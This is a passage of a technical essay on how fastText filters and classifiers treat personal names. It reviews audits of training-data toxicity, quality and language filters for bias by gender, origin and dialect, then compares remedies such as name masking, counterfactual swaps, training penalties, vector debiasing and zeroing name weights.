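A toxicity filter, by contrast, removes text that resembles its positive examples. *Dolma* (2024) describes a training set of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) filtered with fastText classifiers for hate and for sexual content. The classifiers learned from online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The filters scored individual sentences and removed those above 0.4, which was 5.5–7.3% of the text. A cutoff of 0.0004 produced better language models but removed 29–35%, which would have left too little text for the training set. Scoring sentences instead of pages gives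 each name a much larger share of the average.

### Why developers choose fastText

*Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor to score 15 trillion tokens. FastText could do it in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no graphics card.

*DataComp-LM* compared seven ways of selecting pages, and fastText produced the best-performing models. It did better than asking a language model whether each page was useful, which takes more computation.

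The *MoganBert-TR* filter is a fastText classifier trained on about 480,000 of BERT's decisions, and it matched BERT's decisions on 94.4% of new documents. If BERT's decisions depended on names, fastText could have learned that too. An earlier fastText version, which used pretrained word vectors, discarded legitimate short texts, where a name has the most influence.

### What the settings mean for names

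Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on 600,000 examples with the settings below.

| Setting | Effect on names |
|---|---|
| Lower case, accents removed | "José", "JOSE" and "jose" become one word, but so do "Rose" and "rose" |
| Minimum count of 5 | A word that occurs fewer than five times gets no vector of its own |
| Word n-grams up to 3 | A name also affects the score through pairs and triples that include its neighbours |
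| 256 numbers per vector | Almost none, because with two labels only one number per feature matters in the end |
| Three passes, learning rate 0.1 | Half of Shapiro's values for both, so less opportunity to memorise a rare name |
| Cutoff of 0.5 | A page passes if its feature weights for "keep", minus those for "discard", add up to more than zero |

Instead of splitting text into words at spaces, the usual way, Wang and colleagues used the tokenizer of DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model. A tokenizer has a fixed list of common strings, called tokens, and breaks everything else into pieces from that list. FastText then treats each token as a word, so "Daniel" may be one word and "Ximena" may be three.

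The minimum count excludes few rare names, because the tokens that make them up also occur in other words. N-grams can also capture a rare name whole. If "Ximena" is split into three tokens, the 3-gram of those tokens covers the full name, and fastText applies no minimum count to n-grams.

Splitting also increases a name's share of the average. With n-grams up to three, a name of k tokens in the middle of a text is part of 3k + 3 features, while a text of T tokens has 3T − 3 features in total. (This again ignores the end-of-line token.)

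| Length of text | Name of one token | Name of three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 11% | 21% |
| 500 tokens | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Tokenizers split many names into pieces. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* reports that the type of tokenizer BERT uses split 44 of 60 American first names. If one group's names are split more often, those names will make up more of any average taken over tokens.

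### Counting the people a filter removes

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured how often filters remove text that mentions particular groups. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl. They used software to find people's names and linked the names to Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and place of birth. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify.

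They sorted these people into four groups by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

| Filter | Type | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma toxicity filter | fastText | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
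| Perspective | Toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | Toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Shutterstock | Blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase | Blocklist | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | Hashed linear classifier | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | Hashed linear classifier | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

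The fastText filter removed mentions of Western women about three times as often as mentions of Western men. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be from 2.4 to 3.8. Among women, the filter removed Western names slightly more often than non-Western ones. Among men, origin made no visible difference.

The filter removed so little that women's share of mentions in the whole sample fell only from 21.5% to 21.4%. The OpenWebText filter, which favours pages similar to those that Reddit users link to, removed so many more mentions of men that women's share rose to 24.7%.

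That result is weak evidence about fastText quality filters, because neither of the study's two quality filters used fastText. Both were linear classifiers that hash features into a vector of only 1,000 numbers. If the training pages contained 100,000 different words, about 100 words would share each number, so a name could hardly have a weight of its own, whereas in fastText it does.

### Why the gap may not come from names

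Stranisci and Hardmeier did not change any names, so the words around the names could explain the whole gap between women and men. They also looked up the occupations of the people in sentences that the blocklists or toxicity classifiers flagged. The most common occupation among Western women in those sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common before filtering. Men's occupations were much the same in the flagged sentences as in the full sample.

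A sentence about a pornographic actor probably contains sexual words that a toxicity filter would flag no matter who the sentence is about. The occupation figures combine several filters, so they don't show how much of the fastText gap came from such sentences. But profanity-check showed a similar gap between Western women and men, even though it flagged only 36% of the sentences that fastText flagged. This similarity seems more likely to come from what people write about women on the web than from the weights that one fastText model gave their names.

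The method also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so the figures exclude private individuals, who have rarer names and appear in other kinds of text.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the Dolma fastText filter again, along with the two blocklists and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive Reddit posts. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, with the Shutterstock list of sexual words and Meta's Llama Guard for comparison.

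| People mentioned | Dolma fastText filter | Shutterstock blocklist | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 23.5 | 47.3 | 19.4 |
| Women | 25.5 | 61.4 | 30.1 |
| Cisgender people | 23.0 | 48.5 | 21.5 |
| Transgender people | 20.5 | 76.8 | 38.1 |
| Central Americans | 8.1 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
| Southern Asians | 45.2 | 43.4 | 25.8 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails flag mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans too often. The fastText filter's figures support this only weakly for women and not at all for transgender people or Central Americans. Most of the pattern comes from the blocklist and the guardrails. FastText's highest flagging rate was 50.9%, for people questioning their gender, which the paper describes as the filter's only gender signal.

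These rates are far higher than those in the earlier study because the sample includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. This selection can hide a difference between groups or reverse it, as in this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by any filter | 400 | 750 |
| Flagged by fastText | 100 | 150 |
| FastText's share of all sentences | 1.0% | 1.5% |
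| FastText's share of flagged sentences | 25% | 20% |

FastText flags group B more often, but it accounts for a smaller share of that group's flagged sentences because other filters flag the group even more often. This could explain the low figure for transgender people, since the blocklist flagged so many sentences about them.

The published rates also don't fit the paper's description of the sample. If each sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group must add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to only 77%. The researchers may have used one cutoff to select the sentences and another to report the results. Until someone explains this discrepancy, small gaps such as the two-point gap between men and women deserve little weight.

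The audit is also less about names than the earlier study was, because a sentence could count as mentioning a group if it contained a word such as "transgender" or a nationality, even without a personal name.

### What people would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. Of the four filters, only the fastText filter flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need the information.

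The 88.5% figure is for all four filters combined, so it isn't an error rate for fastText alone. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which are probably harder to judge than a typical flagged sentence. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). The results suggest that the filters remove a lot of harmless text, but not that they remove more of it when it mentions women.

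### Language filters and names

Developers of English models usually remove pages in other languages, often with a fastText classifier, before they filter for quality or toxicity. This step can remove most of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a fastText English filter kept 28.2% of a large collection of web data.

A name is a reasonable clue to a text's language, since "Kowalczyk" occurs more often in Polish than in English, but it can also lower the English score of an English page about someone called Kowalczyk. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found signs of this when they applied ten filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. All four language classifiers, including fastText's, gave websites from Asia the lowest English scores, even after the researchers accounted for topic and page length. Among the paragraphs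 that the classifiers had marked as not English, the researchers found English text containing names of people, products and places outside the English-speaking world.

Other pages did contain a second language, and Lucy and colleagues don't report how many low scores were due to names alone. Before they began, they removed every page with a fastText English score of 0.5 or lower, so their results exclude the pages that a typical fastText filter would discard. Their quality classifiers were logistic regressions, not fastText models, and they did not study race or gender. Still, their study is the most direct evidence that names themselves can affect a filter's score.

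### Filters and African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Nine were fastText models, including *DataComp-LM*'s and Dolma's. The researchers compared web pages in this variety with pages in what they call White Mainstream English.

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave pages in African American Language lower average scores than pages in White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions were fastText classifiers with Wikipedia articles among their positive examples, so six or seven of the nine fastText filters scored the African American Language pages lower. Wikipedia alone can't explain the exceptions, because two other fastText filters used it as part of a mixture and still gave higher scores to White Mainstream English.

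Names may have influenced this result by affecting which pages were chosen. Deas and colleagues used another classifier to find pages in African American Language and accepted those with a probability of at least 0.8. They asked speakers to check similar pages from another web collection. The speakers recognised features of African American Language in only 31% of pages with probabilities of 0.8 to 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. It may be reasonable for a quality filter to remove such lists, so part of the measured gap could come from favouring ordinary prose over lists.

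In a second test, the researchers used transcribed conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than both the lyrics and the tweets. The kind of text therefore affects the scores too, so a comparison of dialects needs to use the same kind of text for each.

### A test that would isolate names

None of these studies changed a name while keeping the rest of the text the same, and no such test of a fastText filter for training data appears to have been published. The closest test is in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024), which examined classifiers for tweets. It used software to find people's names, replaced them with common names of the same gender from different countries, and measured how the classifiers' output changed.

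In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, the Dolma filter removed 0.9% of the sentences about Western women and 0.3% of those about Western men. To test whether names explain this gap, researchers could randomly replace the names in those sentences, as described earlier, and run the filter again. Names would explain the gap if the two rates became equal, but not if the rates stayed the same.

Pronouns complicate swapping names, because "she" would remain in a sentence that now contains a man's name. The researchers could draw women's names for the sentences about women and men's names for the others, then swap the lists and repeat the test without changing the pronouns. A separate run that changed only the pronouns would measure their effect.

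The test would also need the usual name-swap controls, including swaps within a group and changes to words other than names. If the filter uses a tokenizer, the names should match in token count as well as frequency.

At the speed *MoganBert-TR* reports, fastText could score a million altered documents in about two minutes. The sample would have to be large, though, because the Dolma filter removes few sentences. It would remove only about 90 of 10,000 sentences about Western women, and changing the name might alter the decision for just a few of those. Researchers could save effort by focusing on sentences with scores near the cutoff, where a name is most likely to change the decision, and then weighting the results to match the full sample.

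## Ways to reduce reliance on names and what each costs

To make a classifier rely less on names, a developer can change the texts, fastText's settings, the training method or the finished model. Which change works depends on whether a name's weight comes from a few training examples, a group pattern in the labels, or pretrained vectors.

### Masking or deleting names

Masking names with a placeholder, as Shapiro did, removes all three sources of weight for the names it detects. In Shapiro's experiment, masking lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, partly because it also removed ordinary words.

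Masking names more carefully may reduce performance less. In *Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks*, Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues (2023) used a BERT model trained to find names, then compared six ways of replacing or deleting them on nine tasks. Four of the tasks involve sorting whole documents into categories. The table gives BERT's F1 scores on those four, as percentages.

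| Task | Original names | One placeholder | Names deleted | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 97.3 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| News bias | 65.3 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| Fraudulent emails | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Bank customers' emails, 19 topics | 62.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 59.5 |

Using a single placeholder changed these scores by half a point or less. The researchers recommend random names instead, but their evidence is weak. Using the same random name for every mention of a person ranked first with BERT and second to last with ERNIE, a similar model. Drawing a new name for each mention ranked last with BERT and first with ERNIE. Random names could also cause a fastText classifier to give the same business a different label each time someone submitted it.

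These documents are longer than business names, and neither model is fastText, so the performance loss may not be as small on two-word texts.

Masking names in only the training data or only the texts being classified can cause problems. When Lothritz and colleagues trained BERT on original news articles, its score for news bias was 65.3 on other original articles but 56.6 on masked ones. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out the opposite problem, in which the training data is masked but the texts being classified still contain names. A fastText model that starts from pretrained vectors would then score those names using whatever associations the vectors contain.

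Placeholders can also carry information about the name. If "Maria Lopez Garcia" becomes three placeholders and "Li Wei" becomes two, the classifier can still use the number of words in the name, which varies between cultures. Replacing each full name with a single placeholder avoids this.

### Whose names the mask misses

The larger problem is that software finds some groups' names more reliably than others'. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested name-masking tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on more than 4,000 names. They inserted the names into 32 sentences from real customer service chats and counted how often each tool missed them. The table gives the percentage missed for first names from New York City birth records.

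| Group most associated with the name | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 21.3 | 43.6 | 22.0 |
| Black | 28.9 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
| Hispanic | 20.1 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| White | 26.9 | 29.2 | 25.9 |

Differences in name frequency don't explain all of this. On another list, matched for frequency, Google's tool missed 51% of the Asian and Pacific Islander names but 19% of the white ones. The companies may have improved their tools since 2022, but a developer can't assume they have closed the gaps.

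All three tools had trouble with short names and with names that are also ordinary words. They missed 42% of first names with another meaning, compared with 24% of the rest. "In" was one of the names they missed most often, and it also made Shapiro's list-based mask delete "Investigations". Because a list of names tends to remove too much and a detector tends to remove too little, combining them requires checking the ambiguous names by hand.

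A mask that misses some groups' names more often than others' can reduce the total effect of names and still leave one group worse off than another. If an unmasked name would change the label of 10% of shops in every group, then at the Google tool's rates, names would still change the labels of about 56 in 1,000 shops with Black-associated names, compared with 29 in 1,000 with white-associated names.

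A name-swap test will not reveal the effect of missed names if every name it uses is on the masking list, because masking makes both versions of each text identical. The auditor should include names that the mask missed and report the miss rate for each group.

### Swapping names in the training data

A developer can also keep names in the training data and try to balance the labels they occur with. The usual method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each training text with its gendered words swapped. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) extended this method to first names in *It's All in the Name: Mitigating Gender Bias with Name-Based Counterfactual Data Substitution*.

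"It's All in the Name" paired the 2,500 most common men's and women's names in US records for swapping, matching them on both frequency and how strongly each name is associated with one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, which is also a common name for men. Matching on gender alone could pair James with Sybil, and the rare name Sybil would then appear mostly in texts that were originally about men called James.

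Counterfactual data substitution changes the original documents instead of adding altered copies. Each document has a 50% chance of having all its gendered words and names swapped, so the training set stays the same size and no document is counted twice.

Suppose a business classifier's training data has "Daniel" with eight jewellers and two craft shops, and "Sandy" with three jewellers and seven craft shops. If the two names are paired, adding a copy of each example with the names swapped gives each name 11 jewellers and nine craft shops. Their weights should then be nearly equal, because the two names also occur with the same other words.

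Swapping names in fixed pairs balances a group pattern but does not stop memorisation. Suppose "Ximena's Oven" is the only text containing that name, and Ximena is paired with Diego. Adding a swapped copy teaches the model to associate both names with bakeries. Substitution, which keeps only one version of the text, would leave the association with Ximena or move it to Diego. A test that swaps names within the training pairs could therefore show almost no effect, while swaps between names from different pairs still change many labels. Drawing several random replacements for each text, instead of using fixed pairs, should spread each name over more labels. These are deductions from how fastText trains, not experimental results.

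Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured word vectors, not a classifier's name weights. In vectors trained on news, substitution with name pairs removed the association between gender and mathematics or art. The association between men's names and careers, the only one they tested with names, fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of the most gendered words.

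The method needs a list of names that suits the population, and the researchers used an American list that treated gender as binary. They suggest the method could work for race but expect suitable pairs to be harder to find. Shapiro's simpler copies lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and left a large difference between men's and women's names.

### Changing fastText's settings

Settings are the easiest thing to change, but each affects only part of the problem. The effects in this table follow from the training rule and the code, but no study appears to have measured name weights before and after such changes.

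| Change | Memorised names | Group patterns in the labels | Associations from pretrained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum count | Removes rare names as single words, but not their word pairs | Leaves common names in place | No effect on names in the pretrained file, which fastText adds back |
| Character pieces off | Little effect, since whole names keep their weights | Stops the model from extending a pattern to new names with similar spelling | No effect, since the file has no vectors for pieces |
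| Fewer passes or smaller steps | Gives one-off names smaller weights | Little effect on common names, which have many examples | Leaves the original associations more intact |
| Keeping only the strongest features | Removes names with weak weights and keeps those with strong ones | Same | Same |

These changes also affect useful words. A minimum count of five removes rare trade words along with rare names. Without character pieces, the model cannot use the similar spelling of "plumber" and "plumbing". Fewer training passes give the model less time to learn from examples of rare trades, as well as from rare names.

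Pruning works against the goal of removing names. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *FASTTEXT.ZIP*, shrink a classifier by keeping the features with the longest vectors. They reject a simple frequency cutoff because common words such as "the" are little help in predicting the label, while some rare words help a lot. Pruning is therefore also likely to keep a rare name with a large arbitrary weight.

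The pruning method also keeps at least one feature from every training text. If the text is only a business's name, such as "Denny's", the model has to keep that name. Without this rule, pruning a model for photo tags to one million features left 38% of the test texts with no features, and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 35.8%. With the rule, accuracy was 43.9%.

Pruning can have little effect on accuracy. On eight standard datasets, compressed models with only 10,000 features lost at most 1.3 percentage points. This shows that a classifier needs few of its features, so a developer could probably remove a list of names from a model for long texts without losing much accuracy. It doesn't show that pruning by vector length removes the right features.

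For all these settings, the clearest sign of failure is a flip rate that stays high when names are swapped within a group. If that rate falls but the groups' average weights still differ, the change has reduced memorisation but not removed the group pattern.

### Penalising a link with names during training

In *What's in a Name? Reducing Bias in Bios without Access to Protected Attributes* (2019), Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues changed the training loss to discourage a classifier from recognising occupations better for people with certain kinds of names. The method doesn't require data on anyone's race or gender.

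They represent each person's name by the average of the pretrained fastText vectors for the first name and surname. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. There are two versions of the penalty, and both use p, the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation.

The cluster version first groups the name vectors by similarity. For each occupation, it calculates the average p in each group and then the average squared difference between these group averages. The penalty is the mean of that squared difference over all occupations.

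The covariance version skips the grouping. For each occupation, it calculates

c = average of (p − average p) × (n − average n)

where n is a person's name vector. The result c is also a vector, and the penalty is its length, averaged over the occupations.

Here is an invented example with four surgeons and name vectors of only one number.

| Surgeon | n | p | (p − 0.7) × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | +1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
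| Lisa | +1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Paul | −1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Daniel | −1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The last column averages −0.15, so the covariance penalty is 0.15. If the women's and men's names are the two clusters, the cluster penalty is (0.85 − 0.55)², or 0.09. The penalties equalise averages between kinds of names, so they can leave arbitrary differences between individuals. For example, both would be zero if Maria and Paul each had a probability of 0.6 and Lisa and Daniel each had 0.8.

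Names are needed only during training, because only the penalty uses them. The penalty changes the weights of words such as "she", and the finished classifier uses those weights for everyone. A woman called Alex can therefore benefit even though her name doesn't indicate her gender. A remedy based on guessing gender from names during classification might miss her.

Romanov and colleagues tested this on a single-layer network, which is close to a fastText classifier with its two layers merged into one. One task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. That dataset had no names, so the researchers assigned each person one that matched their recorded race and gender. The other was to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The table gives results for λ = 2, as percentages. "Correct" is the true positive rate averaged over the labels. The gaps are root mean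 squares over the labels, which give large gaps more influence than a simple average would.

| Data | Penalty | Correct | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.5 | 29.9 | 12.0 |
| Income | Cluster | 79.3 | 25.9 | 8.5 |
| Income | Covariance | 79.0 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Biographies | None | 78.8 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Biographies | Cluster | 78.1 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| Biographies | Covariance | 77.9 | 16.9 | 4.8 |
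| Biographies without first names and pronouns | None | 78.5 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns | Cluster | 77.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns | Covariance | 77.5 | 10.8 | 4.6 |

On the income data, the covariance penalty nearly halved the gender gap and lowered accuracy by half a point. On the biographies, neither penalty reduced the gap by as much as one point, while removing first names and pronouns reduced it by more than six and lowered accuracy less than the penalties did. The race results for biographies are weaker evidence than the gender results because the researchers inferred race from names.

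A stronger penalty can narrow the gaps further. With λ = 6 on the income data, the gender gap fell to 4.6 and the race gap to 3.8, but the share of correct predictions fell by 7.3%. Eliminating the gender gap reduced that share to 50%, no better than guessing between two labels.

The method can also fail on new people. With names and pronouns removed from the biographies, the cluster penalty brought the gender gap down to 5 points in training, but the gap was 11.2 points in the test data. The classifier had more than 11,000 words and 28 occupations, so it had enough weights to satisfy the penalty on the training texts without treating new people more equally. A developer should therefore measure the gap on people who were not in the training set. FastText's ordinary classifier has no option for such a penalty, so a developer who wants one has to write the training procedure in another library.

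### Removing a group direction from word vectors

Another approach removes information about a group from the pretrained vectors. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used names to find that information. They subtracted the average vector of ten common men's names from that of ten common women's names and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. They then replaced every word vector w with

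w − (w · v) v

which leaves no component along v.

The same method works for groups that have no convenient word pairs like "he" and "she". One experiment used half of the European-American and African-American names to find a direction and tested the method on the other half. The names' association with pleasant words fell from 1.80 to 0.43, but the association of men's and women's names with careers and family fell only from 1.62 to 1.22. Scores on word-similarity tests hardly changed, and the score on an analogy test fell from 0.62 to 0.58.

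Dev and Phillips did not test a classifier, and association tests often fail to predict a classifier's decisions. Prost and colleagues tested one and found that the effect of debiasing depends on the details of the method. Standard debiasing removes the gender direction from words that should be neutral but keeps it in words such as "she". Strong debiasing removes it from every word and also gives paired words such as "he" and "she" the same vector.

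*Null It Out* (2020) goes further by removing many directions. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until a new classifier can no longer predict gender. The table compares these methods on the biographies. The two studies calculate gaps differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Method | Occupation classifier | Accuracy, % | Gender gap, points |
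|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debiasing | Recurrent network, GloVe vectors | 81.8 → 80.7 | 9.1 → 11.9 |
| Strong debiasing | Recurrent network, GloVe vectors | 81.8 → 81.7 | 9.1 → 6.9 |
| Repeated removal | Linear, summed fastText vectors | 78.1 → 73.0 | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| Repeated removal | Linear, bag of words | 78.2 → 80.1 | 20.3 → 12.4 |

Standard debiasing widened the gap because it removed variation in ordinary words that had partly masked the gender signal. A separate classifier predicted gender correctly from the network's internal representation 86% of the time with the original vectors, 88% after standard debiasing and 66% after strong debiasing.

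The table of biographies by gender in Prost and colleagues' paper appears to have its male and female columns swapped. It lists 17,263 male and 1,738 female nurses, and 2,023 male and 11,637 female surgeons. If the headings are corrected, 14.8% of the surgeons are women, close to the 14.6% in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data. The mistake should not affect the results, since the study uses only the size of each gap.

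Repeated removal halved the gap for summed fastText vectors but lowered accuracy by five points. It also requires knowing the gender of the people in the training data. Unlike the penalty, it targets only the attributes the developer has labelled.

All these experiments with pretrained vectors kept them frozen. FastText's own classifier always fine-tunes them, so it can relearn a gender association for any name in the labelled examples. Debiasing therefore helps mainly with names that occur only in the pretrained file, unless the developer trains a separate classifier on frozen vectors. If a simple model can still distinguish women's names from men's using the debiased vectors, the debiasing was incomplete.

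### Setting name weights to zero

If retraining is impossible, a developer can edit the model by replacing a name's vector with zeros, which gives the name a weight of zero for every label. If the model uses only whole words, this leaves the vectors of all other words unchanged.

*Predictive Data Selection* provides a precedent by setting the weight of the end-of-line token, rather than a name, to zero. FastText counts this token as a feature, and it makes up more of the average in a short text, so a negative weight would penalise short pages and a positive one would favour them.

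A name with zero weight still counts in the average, unlike an unknown name. With the earlier weight of +2.0 for "Gems" and zero for "Daniel's" and "Sandy's", "Daniel's Gems" and "Sandy's Gems" each get a jeweller probability of 0.73. "Ximena's Gems" gets 0.88 if "Ximena's" is unknown. An office that checks every prediction below 0.8 would therefore check Daniel's and Sandy's shops but not Ximena's. Deleting all names from the text before classification avoids this difference.

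Editing is much less precise in models with word pairs or character pieces. The pair "Maria Lopez" may share its bucket with "fresh flowers", and the piece `la>` occurs in ordinary words as well as names. *Predictive Data Selection* found that leaving out word pairs changed its scores by less than 0.02, but its classifier sorted web pages. In a two-word business name, the pair is one of only three features and could matter much more.

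*NLPGuard* (2024) finds words to remove by taking the 400 most important words for each occupation and having a language model mark those related to protected attributes. A developer could do the same with the words that have the largest label weights in a fastText model. This would miss names with moderate weights, so it should only supplement a name list.

The loss in accuracy is easy to measure by running the same test set before and after the edit. If swapping one edited name for another still changes the label, word pairs or character pieces must be the cause.

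### When a name is legitimate evidence

One objection to all these remedies is that a name can be good evidence for the right label. "Denny's" is a restaurant chain, and the owner of a restaurant called "Luigi's" may have chosen the name to tell customers that it serves Italian food. Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly argue that an association between the word vectors for "engineer" and "car" may have little to do with gender, so removing it would discard useful information.

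There is good reason to keep some names in some tasks, but not to leave every name in the model. Learning that Denny's is a restaurant doesn't help a model classify a plumber called Denny. A developer can keep a list of brands and match the whole business name, so that "Denny's" stays and "Denny's Plumbing" becomes "_ Plumbing".

Cuisine is harder because the same name can advertise a menu and reveal a family's origin. "Luigi's" may be reasonable evidence for "Italian" if the classifier only sorts businesses already known to be restaurants. If it sorts all businesses, the same name could push a roofing firm towards "Restaurant". Training a separate cuisine classifier for restaurants would let the name count as evidence of cuisine without affecting how other businesses are classified.

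A group pattern can also improve accuracy without being fair to individuals. Suppose 100 women and 100 men run shops with equally vague names, such as "Sandy's Treasures". Sixty of the women sell crafts and 40 sell jewellery, while 40 of the men sell crafts and 60 sell jewellery. A classifier that relies on the owner's name labels all the women's shops "Homecraft" and all the men's "Jeweller", and gets 120 of the 200 right. A classifier that ignores the owner's name can get only 100 right. The first classifier is more accurate, but it mislabels every woman who sells jewellery and every man who sells crafts.

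Some of the accuracy that Shapiro lost may have been of this kind, so a drop in accuracy after masking is not always a reason to restore the names. The developer should check whether the new errors involve brands, ordinary words masked by mistake, or shops whose labels the model had guessed from their owners' names. If the rest of the text is vague, asking for a description of the business is better than any of these remedies because it adds evidence about the trade.

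### Choosing a remedy

The starting points below are based on the experimental results and the deductions about fastText's training. Stakes are high if a wrong label could affect someone's money, job or legal status.

| Text | Task and stakes | Start with | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about five words | Predicting a trade, high stakes | Mask names, ask for a description, and have a person review vague cases | Swaps with names the mask missed, and the true positive rate gap for each label |
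| Up to about five words | Predicting a trade, low stakes | Mask names but keep a list of whole brand names | Accuracy on brands and on words that are also names |
| Up to about five words | Predicting a restaurant's cuisine, low stakes | Keep names, but use the model only for restaurants | Errors for restaurants whose cuisine doesn't match the owner's name |
| Tens of words | Classifying people, high stakes | Remove names and gendered words, then try a penalty or repeated removal if a gap remains | Gaps on people who were not in the training data |
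| Hundreds of words | Sorting by topic, low stakes | Raise the minimum count and leave character pieces off | Swaps in texts whose two most likely labels are close |
| Hundreds of words | Filtering training data, with effects on whole groups | Retrain with names masked | Removal rates by group, and swaps in texts near the cutoff |
| Any length | Retraining is impossible | Delete names from incoming texts, or set their weights to zero in a whole-word model | Accuracy before and after, and probabilities for known and unknown names |
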